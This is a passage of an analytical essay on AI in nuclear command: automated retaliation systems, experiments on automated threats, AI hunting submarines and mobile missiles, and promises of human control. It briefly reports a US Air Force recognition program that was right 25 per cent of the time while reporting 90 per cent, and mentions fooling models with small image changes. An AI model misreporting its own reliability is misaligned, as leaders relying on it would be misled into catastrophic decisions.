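*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes the claim that leaders are running out of time to respond to an attack. Over long distances, hypersonic glide vehicles are slower than ordinary intercontinental missiles, so leaders would have more time to respond. The vehicles are harder to track, and leaders might not know their targets until late, but satellites would still show how many were coming. Russia's Poseidon torpedo could destroy a port but could not reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast are a real threat to Washington, but dozens of Soviet submarines could have posed the same threat during the Cold War. Even if Washington were destroyed, some American missile submarines would still be at sea.

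This weakens the case for speed more than the case for a system that could retaliate after the leaders are dead. An old threat may still be unsolved, and submarines at sea are of little use if no valid order reaches them. O'Brien answers that there are cheaper ways to keep someone in command: mobile command posts, spare communication links, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Submarines could also carry a sealed letter telling the captain what to do if the government no longer exists, as British submarines do.

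The United States has also had a human version of Perimeter. According to Blair, presidents from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s gave some military commanders authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter used almost the same conditions, but a general would have judged whether they held and could have asked questions that nobody wrote into a program. Blair wanted presidents to revoke such authority because it lets officers start a nuclear war without civilian approval.

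O'Brien also doubts that a machine could cope with the evidence. A program can master the board game Go because the position of every piece is always visible. Before attacking, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and it would then destroy many of the sensors and links. O'Brien asks how a system tolerant enough to ignore missing data would do its job better than people. AI has advanced a lot since he wrote in 2019, so its trouble with ambiguous data is a weaker objection now. Missing data remains a problem, because even a more intelligent system would receive nothing from a destroyed satellite.

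*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) gives two pieces of evidence that support the critics. The first is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets fed it mainly data that confirmed their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983. The second is a series of war games in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system. Many did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that option launched a nuclear attack. An enemy that found a flaw in a dead hand could likewise be tempted to disable it and strike before anyone repaired it.

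### Why a machine's threat may be easier to believe

There is an old argument that removing human choice, which the critics treat as a defect, can also be an advantage. If both sides can retaliate, carrying out a nuclear threat is close to suicide, so an enemy may reasonably suspect a bluff. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, compared the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent the crash.

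The threat can work even if the other driver is unsure whether the steering wheel was thrown out of the window. Suppose, with invented scores, that a driver loses 1 point for swerving while the other goes straight, gains 1 point if only the other swerves, scores 0 if both swerve and loses 100 in a crash. Suppose also that the opponent will swerve unless he has thrown away his wheel. If *p* is the probability that he has, going straight is worth (1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average and swerving is worth −*p*, so swerving is better whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. If the crash were worse, an even lower probability would be enough to make swerving better.

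Leaders can give up control in other ways, for instance by putting missiles on high alert or letting officers decide, but a person must still choose to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that an automated system commits a leader more firmly, because the destruction a nuclear war would cause doesn't deter a computer unless it is programmed to take that into account. This is also dangerous, because a leader can't intervene if the adversary turns out to be unable to back down, and both sides may commit themselves in this way at the same time.

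Herman Kahn, another Cold War strategist, accepted that a doomsday machine would give deterrence the best chance of working. But in an essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he rejected it because a failure would kill too many people and kill them "too automatically".

Schelling's argument does not fit Lowther and McGiffin's proposal very well. Their president could switch the system back to manual, so the commitment to retaliate would be reversible. Automation would also add less to the credibility of their threat, because an enemy that launches a large nuclear attack already has good reason to expect retaliation. It would add most to threats that a sane leader would not want to carry out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) make a similar distinction in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, calling Perimeter fundamentally defensive but warning that a state could use the same technology to protect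 a conquest.

### Testing the argument on British MPs

*Delegating Destruction* reports three experiments on this offensive use. Participants read about an imagined crisis in 2030, in which the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

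In one version, Putin himself decides whether to launch. In the other, he announces that Russian AI will launch automatically if warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on. To measure how believable the threat was, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. To measure how well the threat worked, they said whether they would support British participation in a NATO attack that crossed it.

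Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and then on Members of Parliament. The first sample read that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. The second sample and the MPs read a milder text without that sentence. Each member of the public read one of the two threats. Because there were so few MPs, each of them read both, in random order.

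| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Effect of automation on the expected chance of Russian nuclear use | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% for both threats) |
| Effect on willingness to cross Putin's line | Down, with strong opposition at 20% instead of 10.9% | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
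| Effect on the expected chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

All three experiments gave some support to the argument, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Both public samples found the automated threat more believable, but only the first was significantly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down, although they did not find the threat more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* leaves out these differences in its opening summary, which says that automated threats were both more credible and more effective.

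The MPs' answers are the most relevant and the hardest to explain. According to the theory, people back down mainly because they believe the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Both explanations are plausible, and the second was already part of their theory, but which is right cannot be determined from the MPs' answers. The nine-point effect is also small in absolute terms, about ten of the 117 MPs.

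The scenario also assumed that Putin was known to have switched on the automated system. In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might not know whether he had, and he could claim to have done so without taking the risk. *Delegating Destruction* acknowledges that such doubt could weaken the threat. Even without that doubt, between 42 and 47 per cent of the first public sample supported crossing Putin's line. The experiments are reasonable evidence that automation can frighten some people into caution, but they tell us little about how a cabinet would act with missiles pointed at it.

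### Side effects and a warning

The public's greater fear of an accident might discourage a government from building such a system, or it might help a government that has one, because its opponents would have another reason to back down. In *Out of the Loop*, the MPs put the chance of an accident at 28.2 per cent with automation and 26.3 per cent without it, a difference too small to be significant.

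Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected an automated threat to make people more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. It had no more effect on these attitudes than an ordinary nuclear threat. But *Out of the Loop* also found that, compared with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, both kinds of nuclear threat increased fear of Russia and support for much higher defence spending, and reduced support for disarmament. The harm to the state making the threat would come slowly, as its rivals rearmed, while any benefit would come during the crisis, so a leader who thinks mostly about the next few weeks might make such a threat anyway.

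Schwartz and Horowitz write that their results do "not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems", because of the risk of nuclear war and the ethics of reducing human control. They want governments to prepare for adversaries that might adopt them. *Out of the Loop* suggests that a threatened state could publicly commit itself to standing firm. That could persuade an attacker that its threat will not work, but in Schelling's game both drivers would then have thrown away their steering wheels, and neither could swerve to avoid a crash.

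### The six tests for automated retaliation

The table applies Lin's tests to Perimeter, as Thompson describes it, and to the American proposal in automatic mode.

| Lin's test | Perimeter with an officer who can refuse | American system on automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | No | No |
| Commercial counterpart | No, since a dead man's switch on a tram stops the machine | Partly, in automated share trading |
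| Time for review | Perhaps, if the bunker survives | No |
| Ground truth | Yes for an explosion, no for whether the leaders are dead | Not until warheads land |
| Separable | Yes, since it stays off in normal times | Partly, since the president can return to manual |
| Remedy | Only until the officer acts | None after launch |

Automated trading is a discouraging precedent for automated retaliation. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Prices recovered, but the damage from a nuclear strike would be irreversible.

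Perimeter clearly passes one of the tests, while the proposed American system passes none. Both have very high stakes and no remedy after launch, so a rule against that combination would exclude them regardless of their other results. The manual mode, by contrast, is a form of decision support, and a president could benefit from thinking about nuclear options before a crisis even if the country never bought the software.

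The best argument for Perimeter is that it may have let Soviet leaders wait instead of launching on warning. The tests do not capture this argument, though Lin's principle about nuclear posture does allow for it. But a state can gain the same freedom to wait from hidden submarines, command posts that would survive an attack and a clear line of succession, without giving a machine any part in the decision. The United States has all of these. *Nukes and AI* says in its introduction that America does not need an automated nuclear chain of command "but Russia does". The argument for a dead hand would be harder to dismiss for any state that doubted its submarines or mobile missiles would survive a first strike.

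## Finding submarines and mobile missiles: AI as a threat to retaliation

Missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles give a state time to check a warning of attack only while they stay hidden, and AI could help an enemy find them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin gives the example of an adversary that combines AI with advanced sensors to locate submarines. That adversary might be more tempted to try a disarming first strike, meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them.

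AI could help an attacker find submarines and mobile missiles by combining sonar recordings, satellite images and intercepted radio signals that are inconclusive on their own. It could detect a faint engine noise among the sounds of waves and shipping, or steer uncrewed vehicles that search for weeks and choose which contact to follow. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that an attacker could also prevent retaliation by disabling the enemy's command links or shooting down the missiles that survived.

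### How far a submarine can go in a day

Suppose a hunter locates a submarine exactly and then loses it. If the submarine moves at 5 knots (5 nautical miles an hour) in an unknown direction, after *t* hours it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 5*t* nautical miles. The circle's area is π × (5*t*)², so the area to search quadruples each time *t* doubles.

| Time since last located | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Attack submarines needed to sweep that area in a day |
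|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.5 | 20 | 1 |
| 6 hours | 30 | 2,800 | About 2 |
| 1 day | 120 | 45,000 | About 32 |
| 2 days | 240 | 181,000 | About 129 |

The last column uses assumptions from *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), a study of whether American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines can survive. Under those assumptions, an attack submarine, the type that hunts other vessels, searches at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side, so it covers about 1,400 square nautical miles a day. The column makes the search look easier than it would be, because the circle keeps growing during the search.

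Suppose a sensor could scan the whole circle at once, in squares one nautical mile across, and wrongly reported a submarine in 1 square in 10,000. A day after the last sighting, each scan would produce four or five false contacts and at most one real one. Without a recent sighting, the hunter would have to scan an entire patrol area. If that covered 10 million square kilometres, hourly scans would produce about 7,000 false contacts a day. Engineers could make the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more submarines. Stefanick adds that when false contacts become too dense, tracking software can lose the real submarine however much computing power it has.

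The attacker would also need to know the submarine's position recently enough to hit it. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of 20 square nautical miles. If one warhead destroyed any submarine within a nautical mile (an invented figure), the attacker would need at least seven warheads to cover that area. With a day-old position, it would need more than 14,000, more than any country has.

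The attacker also has to destroy nearly all the submarines at about the same time, because one survivor could carry dozens of warheads and the first sinking would alert the others. If ten are at sea and the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). A breakthrough that exposed every submarine of the same design could push that chance towards 90 per cent, because the outcomes would no longer be independent.

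### Can AI find submarines?

During the Cold War, American attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines out of port and stayed behind them. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former American fleet commander, as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". But nuclear submarines have become much quieter since then, and in 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

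Stefanick calculates how long ten American attack submarines might take today to find five Chinese or Russian missile submarines, each patrolling a separate area of 600,000 square kilometres. Stefanick assumes that the hunters know the boundaries of those areas, never get a false alarm and meet no resistance. If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If they moved, they could enter water that the hunters had already searched. The chance of finding a particular one within *t* days would then be roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/63), or about 95 per cent after 180 days. The chance of finding all five would be 77 per cent after 180 days and only about 10 per cent after 60.

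AI could improve those odds. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without transmitting, could improve detection, and he called the gains evolutionary. Even such gains could matter in a long war. If better software doubled the detection range in Stefanick's example, the same formula would give the hunters about a 45 per cent chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days. The hunters would still have to follow each submarine undetected until the attack.

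Physics limits how well software can detect submarines. Averaging *n* independent samples of a steady sound improves the ratio of signal to noise by about √*n*, so a sound one-tenth as strong as the noise needs about 100 samples just to equal it. While those samples are being collected, the submarine moves and the ocean distorts the sound. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive detects it only 10 times as far away. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that even a very sensitive quantum sensor would have a range of only a few kilometres. They add that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no surface waves that a satellite could detect.

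Ocean warming is also mostly helping submarines stay hidden. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

Analysts disagree more sharply about uncrewed vehicles. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that drones able to track American missile submarines are a matter of "when", not "if". Slow drones are hard to hear, and a submarine that looked for them with active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound, would reveal its own position. Stefanick objects that tracking would take too many drones. Each drone would run out of energy, so it would have to hand over the tracking to another drone nearby. If drones could signal one another over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 of them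 on station at once.

Stationing a group of drones outside each port would take far fewer vehicles, which makes it the more plausible threat. But the defender can concentrate sensors there and search behind a departing submarine for anything following it. Stefanick expects AI to help the defender at least as much as the hunter. A navy can record its home waters for years and train its models on the recordings. It can also play recorded submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers as a decoy, and generative AI could make these decoys more convincing.

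A submarine's exposure also depends on where it patrols. Russian and Chinese missile submarines mostly stay in defended seas near home, known as bastions, which cover about 3 million square kilometres for each country. American ones can use tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Erickson (2026) writes that China's ability to detect submarines is improving inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, but is much more limited beyond it. Horowitz (2026) discussed China's underwater drones and its "Transparent Oceans" surveillance initiative in testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China. He called his conclusions tentative because so little information is public.

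### Can AI find missiles on trucks?

Missiles on land can also hide by moving. Russia, China and North Korea all have launchers that can leave their bases and disperse. In 1991, American-led forces diverted hundreds of strike sorties to look for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, in what Breaking Defense calls a "largely fruitless effort". Sensors have improved greatly since then. Lieber and Press (2017) argued that more accurate weapons and a revolution in remote sensing had made nuclear forces around the world considerably more vulnerable.

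Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which coincide only about 30 per cent of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it used to be expensive. Fetter and Sankaran cite 2007 estimates that watching an area in good detail 75 per cent of the time would take 88 radar satellites, at about $1 billion each.

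The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million. Each covers only about a hundredth of the area that one of the billion-dollar designs would, so the saving for the same coverage is smaller than the difference in price. Still, Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small satellites could provide persistent coverage. An attacker would need nearly persistent coverage, because a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could move 20 kilometres while a missile was in flight.

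Software would then have to tell launchers from ordinary vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran write that a program that mistook only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher. If intelligence narrowed the search to an area with 10,000 vehicles per launcher, the same error rate would produce only one false target for each real one. Launchers are therefore much easier to find near their bases than after they have dispersed.

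The defender can make recognition harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would have looked like an ordinary lorry from the outside. A military could also deploy hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one. Researchers have shown that tiny changes to an image can make a model misclassify it, and that changes that fool one model often fool others. A defender might therefore be able to deceive the attacker's software without having access to it.

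A US Air Force experiment shows how misleading such software can be. Engineers trained a program to recognise a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right 25 per cent of the time but reported a 90 per cent success rate. A leader who trusted that figure might order a strike that left most of the launchers intact.

These results come from older models, and image recognition has since improved a great deal. Fetter and Sankaran also cite a 2020 warning that progress in deep learning was becoming unsustainably expensive, but that warning has proved largely wrong. Their point about secrecy should last longer. A military can save its best disguises for wartime, so an attacker cannot test its software against them beforehand.

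*Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that other scholars underestimate mobile missiles because they assume militaries will operate them badly. In his model, simple changes in how crews operate the missiles are enough to keep them survivable. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) was more cautious. Li thought fairly simple countermeasures could prevent a proposed American radar system from tracking China's launchers continuously, but that the American arsenal was large enough to leave their survival in doubt. A state with many warheads can attack a whole area without knowing exactly where the launchers are.

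### Will hiding keep working?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent argument that AI could threaten retaliation. It argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike feasible. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers the detection of submarines and launchers alongside precision strikes and missile defence. When these are combined, none of them has to be perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first strike destroys 95 per cent of an enemy's 300 warheads and missile defences stop 80 per cent of the rest. Only three warheads would get through, but they could still destroy three cities.

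AI systems already do original research, so a state with a big lead in AI might discover a detection method its rivals had not considered. But it would also have to build the sensors and install them across an ocean or in orbit. Stefanick expects rivals to notice any serious effort to watch whole oceans, which would give them time to prepare decoys and jamming. Pimpale's scenario is most dangerous if the breakthrough needs only new software for sensors already in place, because rivals would then have little to notice.

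Asia Times reports that the engineer David Stupples thinks the oceans could become transparent by the mid-2030s, and that Chinese articles have credited an AI system with cutting the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI point out that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. *Transparent Oceans?*, an earlier Australian study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warned that submarines might find it impossible to counter future detection.

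Most of the detailed recent work reaches the opposite conclusion. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduced a set of studies of submarines, mobile missiles, command systems and missile defence, which together suggested that America's prospects of limiting the damage from a major rival's retaliation were "poor and declining". Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades, and Stefanick expects American ones to remain essentially invulnerable at sea for at least 20 years.

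AI is improving so fast that forecasts this long are uncertain. The arguments from physics and geography are more reliable than the assessments of what algorithms can do. Together they suggest that American submarines are the safest of these forces and that a small fleet of mobile missiles, such as North Korea's, is much less safe. Fetter and Sankaran report that the US military has begun research on using machine learning to spot North Korean launch preparations and to track and target the missiles in a crisis.

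### Fear of exposure

A government may act on a fear that its submarines or mobile missiles can be found, even if the fear is wrong. A submarine's crew can search for a pursuer, but they cannot prove that none is there. Navies keep their detection methods secret, so a false claim that submarines can be tracked is hard to disprove. A worried government might build more warheads, let commanders fire without waiting for orders, or adopt launch on warning. If it starts moving its mobile missiles out of their bases, a rival may see the preparations and think it has only a few hours to destroy them.

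Fear could also grow by accident during a conventional war. American attack submarines might enter a Chinese bastion to hunt other attack submarines, and Beijing might conclude that they were targeting its nuclear forces. Stefanick cites a recommendation that the United States consider limiting such operations, even if that reduced its conventional advantage.

A state cannot reduce this danger by limiting AI in its own command system. The United States could ban AI from warning, planning and launch decisions, but China would have just as much reason to worry if the US Navy used AI to find Chinese submarines. China might then take more risks with AI in its own command system, if Horowitz is right that states do so when they doubt their ability to retaliate. To reduce the danger, each side would have to limit what it does to the other's forces, and Lin doubts that anyone could verify such limits.

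Lin's six tests offer little help here because they mainly concern what would happen if an AI system failed, whereas a program for finding submarines could be most destabilising if it worked. Such a program might pass several of the tests. For example, the task has a clear ground truth, since a submarine is either there or not. A government using the tests would also need to consider how a rival would respond if the program succeeded.

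### The case for better detection

Better detection can also give governments less reason to assume the worst about their rivals. Fetter and Sankaran note that satellites make it easier to count a rival's weapons, see whether they are on alert and check that it is keeping to arms-control agreements. Asia Times similarly suggests that making submarines easier to find might discourage surprise attacks, although it might also set off a race to hide them again. Reassurance requires much less information than a first strike does. A monthly count of launchers at their bases would be enough to reveal a build-up, but an attacker would need locations for every launcher that were no more than minutes old.

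Some strategists want the more demanding capability as well, because deterrence might fail. If a nuclear war had begun, destroying an enemy's remaining missiles could save millions of lives. But the enemy would see the capability in peacetime and might expand its arsenal or plan to fire sooner. If the ability to find mobile missiles halved the expected deaths in a nuclear war but made such a war twice as likely, the overall expected number of deaths would not change. The case for damage limitation is therefore strongest against a small arsenal that the attacker could almost eliminate, but the owner of such an arsenal also has the most reason to fire first.

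## Promises of human control, and proposals to go further

Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to stop looking for each other's submarines and mobile missiles, but each can limit AI in its own command system and say so publicly. The United States, Britain, France, China and Pakistan, five of the nine nuclear-armed states, have officially endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, also puts the figure at just over half. The statements cover different steps between a sensor reading and a launch, so a system that breaks one state's promise can be consistent with another's.

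### What five states have promised

The Biden administration made the broadest American promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of nuclear policy. It said that a person would always stay "in the loop" for every step "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" seems to extend the promise to the officers who assess a warning and the staff who draw up options. Saalman (2026) points out in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that the Trump administration published no review in 2025, so outsiders cannot be sure that the promise still stands.

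Britain's defence ministry promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, regardless of how it used AI. A month later, in a joint paper submitted to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Britain, France and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. Britain's own promise is weaker than the joint one, because a prime minister can have political control of the weapons while depending entirely on a machine for advice.

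Congress has put a narrower principle into law. Under a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Someone must therefore act before a presidential order leads to a launch. But the section is a statement of policy, and the principle does not cover the warnings and advice that inform the order.

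In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the American account, affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account adds the words "instead of AI". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, said on ChinaTalk that the two governments had put the same sentence in their official accounts, which was not quite an agreement. A year later, Mennesson and Harjani found that both governments still disclosed little about AI in their command systems.

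China has since used vaguer language. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, it called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. It had used similar wording at the United Nations in 2021. Nuclear weapons could be among the relevant systems, so the white paper does not contradict the Lima statement, but it commits China to less.

China has also declined to endorse the declarations of the REAIM summits, international meetings on responsible military AI. Pakistan joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the 2024 summit's Blueprint for Action, which calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions.

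| Statement | What people must control | Does it allow fully automated warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions | Probably not, depending on which actions are "critical" |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Nuclear weapons, at the political level | Yes |
| British, French and American paper, 2022 | Informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Probably not, depending on which actions are "critical" |
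| US law for fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Nuclear decision-making | Unclear |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | "Relevant weapons systems" | Unclear |

Perry World House, a global policy research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in November 2026 that governments had found it relatively easy to disavow algorithms that launch weapons on their own, but had not yet formally committed to renouncing them. A new American, British or Chinese government could drop most of these promises by publishing a new policy, though only Congress could repeal the American law.

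### Four states without a clear position

Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025). The lack of a clear position is weak evidence that any of them plans to automate a launch. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, said that such powerful weapons need "constant human attention". But he called replacing the human decision-maker "currently impractical", saying that specialists had not fully studied the technology. That objection could disappear once Russian engineers trust their systems.

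India's 2003 outline of its nuclear command allows only a political council chaired by the prime minister to authorise nuclear use, but it sets no limit on how much of the council's information may come from a machine. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily promise how it would command them. North Korea's silence on human control is more worrying because its 2022 law on nuclear forces allows pre-emptive use, and a government that might fire first has more reason to value speed.

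In closed meetings, officials from some states without nuclear weapons have objected that promising human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. SIPRI reports that the United States left the principle out of an updated declaration on military AI when it sought these states' support. Their concern is understandable, but governments could address it by stating that human control does not make nuclear use acceptable. Dropping the principle removed a useful safeguard from the declaration and did not make anyone less likely to use nuclear weapons.

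### What a bare promise permits

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin imagines a fully automated chain that runs from sensor data to a confident recommendation. Suppose the leader sees only two lines on a screen, one giving a 97 per cent chance that an attack is under way and the other recommending a response. If the leader approves the response and officers send the order, people have made the decision and carried it out, which may be all that a promise of human control requires.

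Lin writes that such a chain technically satisfies a requirement that a human be in the loop or in political control. He is right about the British strategy, the Lima statement and the principle in the American law. He is less clearly right about the 2022 posture review and the joint paper with Britain and France, because interpreting the sensor data surely informs the decision. A government that wanted to build the chain would have to argue that none of the automated steps was "critical". SIPRI found that no state has fully specified which actions must stay under human control, so a government could try to make that argument.

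A promise of human control also sets no minimum time for the human to think. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. An official who accepted a machine's answer in that time would have only formal control. SIPRI thinks the experience gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI, even though it has endorsed human control.

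The Lima wording might even permit the automatic mode of an American dead hand. Supporters of such a system could say that the president had kept control by choosing the responses in advance. The principle in the American law is stricter because it requires human action when the order is carried out. But it would not prevent a president from acting on a false warning produced by a machine.

In November 2026, "AI and Nuclear Command" in *Arms Control Today* argued that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Governments have already done some of this work for conventional autonomous weapons. According to a 2024 United Nations report on their discussions, people need enough information about the weapon and the situation. They must also be able to exercise judgement, restrict the targets and duration of an attack, change the mission, and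 interrupt or switch off the system.

A nuclear version could require officers to see the direct sensor feeds, be able to telephone a radar site, and regularly practise without the AI. It could also require the leader to hear from an adviser who has not relied on the program. Being able to switch off the system would help much less, because nobody can recall a launched ballistic missile.

Agreement on such details would still be difficult. In the talks on conventional weapons, Russia has called the notion of "meaningful" control inappropriate. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional weapons, a lower standard than the human control it promises for nuclear ones. Saalman notes that this could complicate rules for systems that can carry either kind of warhead. A missile's targeting program, for example, might have to meet a different standard depending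 on which warhead it carried.

"AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might," published in *AI Frontiers*, is more dismissive of the Lima statement, arguing that Biden and Xi found it easy to rule out AI launch decisions because neither would have considered them anyway. This is probably true of those two leaders, but the statement could still influence a successor who was more worried about a surprise attack. It also gives officials a reason to reject proposals like Lowther and McGiffin's.

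The larger weakness is that all these promises cover only a state's use of its own weapons. The Arms Control Association warned in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (July 2026) that AI able to monitor a rival's nuclear forces continuously could encourage pre-emptive strikes. A state could build such a system without breaking any promise in the table. A faulty intelligence report like the one about the Chinese ship would not break any of them either.

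### Can anyone verify a limit on AI?

Lin doubts that states could agree on limits to AI that threatens each other's nuclear forces. Each would hold back only if its rivals did too, and would want to check that they had. During the Cold War, satellites could see missile silos, submarines under construction and missile tests, but AI development is mostly civilian and takes place indoors. Even inspectors who got inside couldn't tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code it was running, and a determined cheat could disguise the code's purpose. A state that complied might also give up capabilities useful to its economy and armed forces.

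From this, Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Many analysts still find arms control attractive, and Lin cites some of them, including Haleema Saadia and colleagues, whose 2025 article *AI and Nuclear Decisions* looks towards an arms-control framework. The strength of Lin's objection depends on what an agreement would limit.

Rivals cannot see each other's code from outside, but they would have a reasonable chance of noticing equipment such as the drones or sensors needed to track submarines across an ocean. States could therefore limit this equipment without inspecting any software. These limits would fail if a breakthrough required only new software for existing sensors. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested in 2018 that AI could also help monitor nuclear facilities under a disarmament agreement.

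It would also fail to verify human control, because satellite photographs of a missile can't show whether the person in the bunker is allowed to refuse to launch it. American intelligence tracked the 1984 test of Perimeter, yet experts still disagree about whether an officer had to approve a launch.

The most hopeful evidence on inspections comes from Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Lin cites this report to support his point that AI development is hard to observe, but Baker argues, after reviewing three types of nuclear agreement, that suitable preparation could make AI agreements about as manageable to verify as past nuclear ones. Governments would need affordable ways to check computer hardware without exposing secrets, and would need to start with an incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly once they had the political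 will.

Baker's argument applies especially to AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could plausibly find and monitor a large data centre, but a finished model that interprets radar data might run on a few computers in a command post, where chip inspections would be far less useful. Participants in a March 2026 workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) stressed that AI and nuclear weapons differ fundamentally, even though they often compared the two.

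Inspecting a command post would be dangerous in another way, because someone who can read the code of a warning system can learn how to deceive it. A partial solution would be a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that is calculated from a program and changes if the program does. Inspectors could check that the software still matched its registered fingerprint without reading the code. But they would not know from the fingerprint what the program did, and they might never find a second computer in the next room. Lin's argument about inspections is therefore still strong for nuclear command itself.

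His argument about forgone benefits is much weaker when applied to a narrow limit. To illustrate, suppose a state loses 50 points if others catch it cheating. If cheating gains it 10 points, a detection chance above 20 per cent deters it, because the expected loss exceeds the gain (0.2 × 50 = 10). If cheating gains it 100 points, even certain detection does not deter it. The ability to destroy a rival's submarines could be worth a great deal, so an agreement to forgo it would need very good verification.

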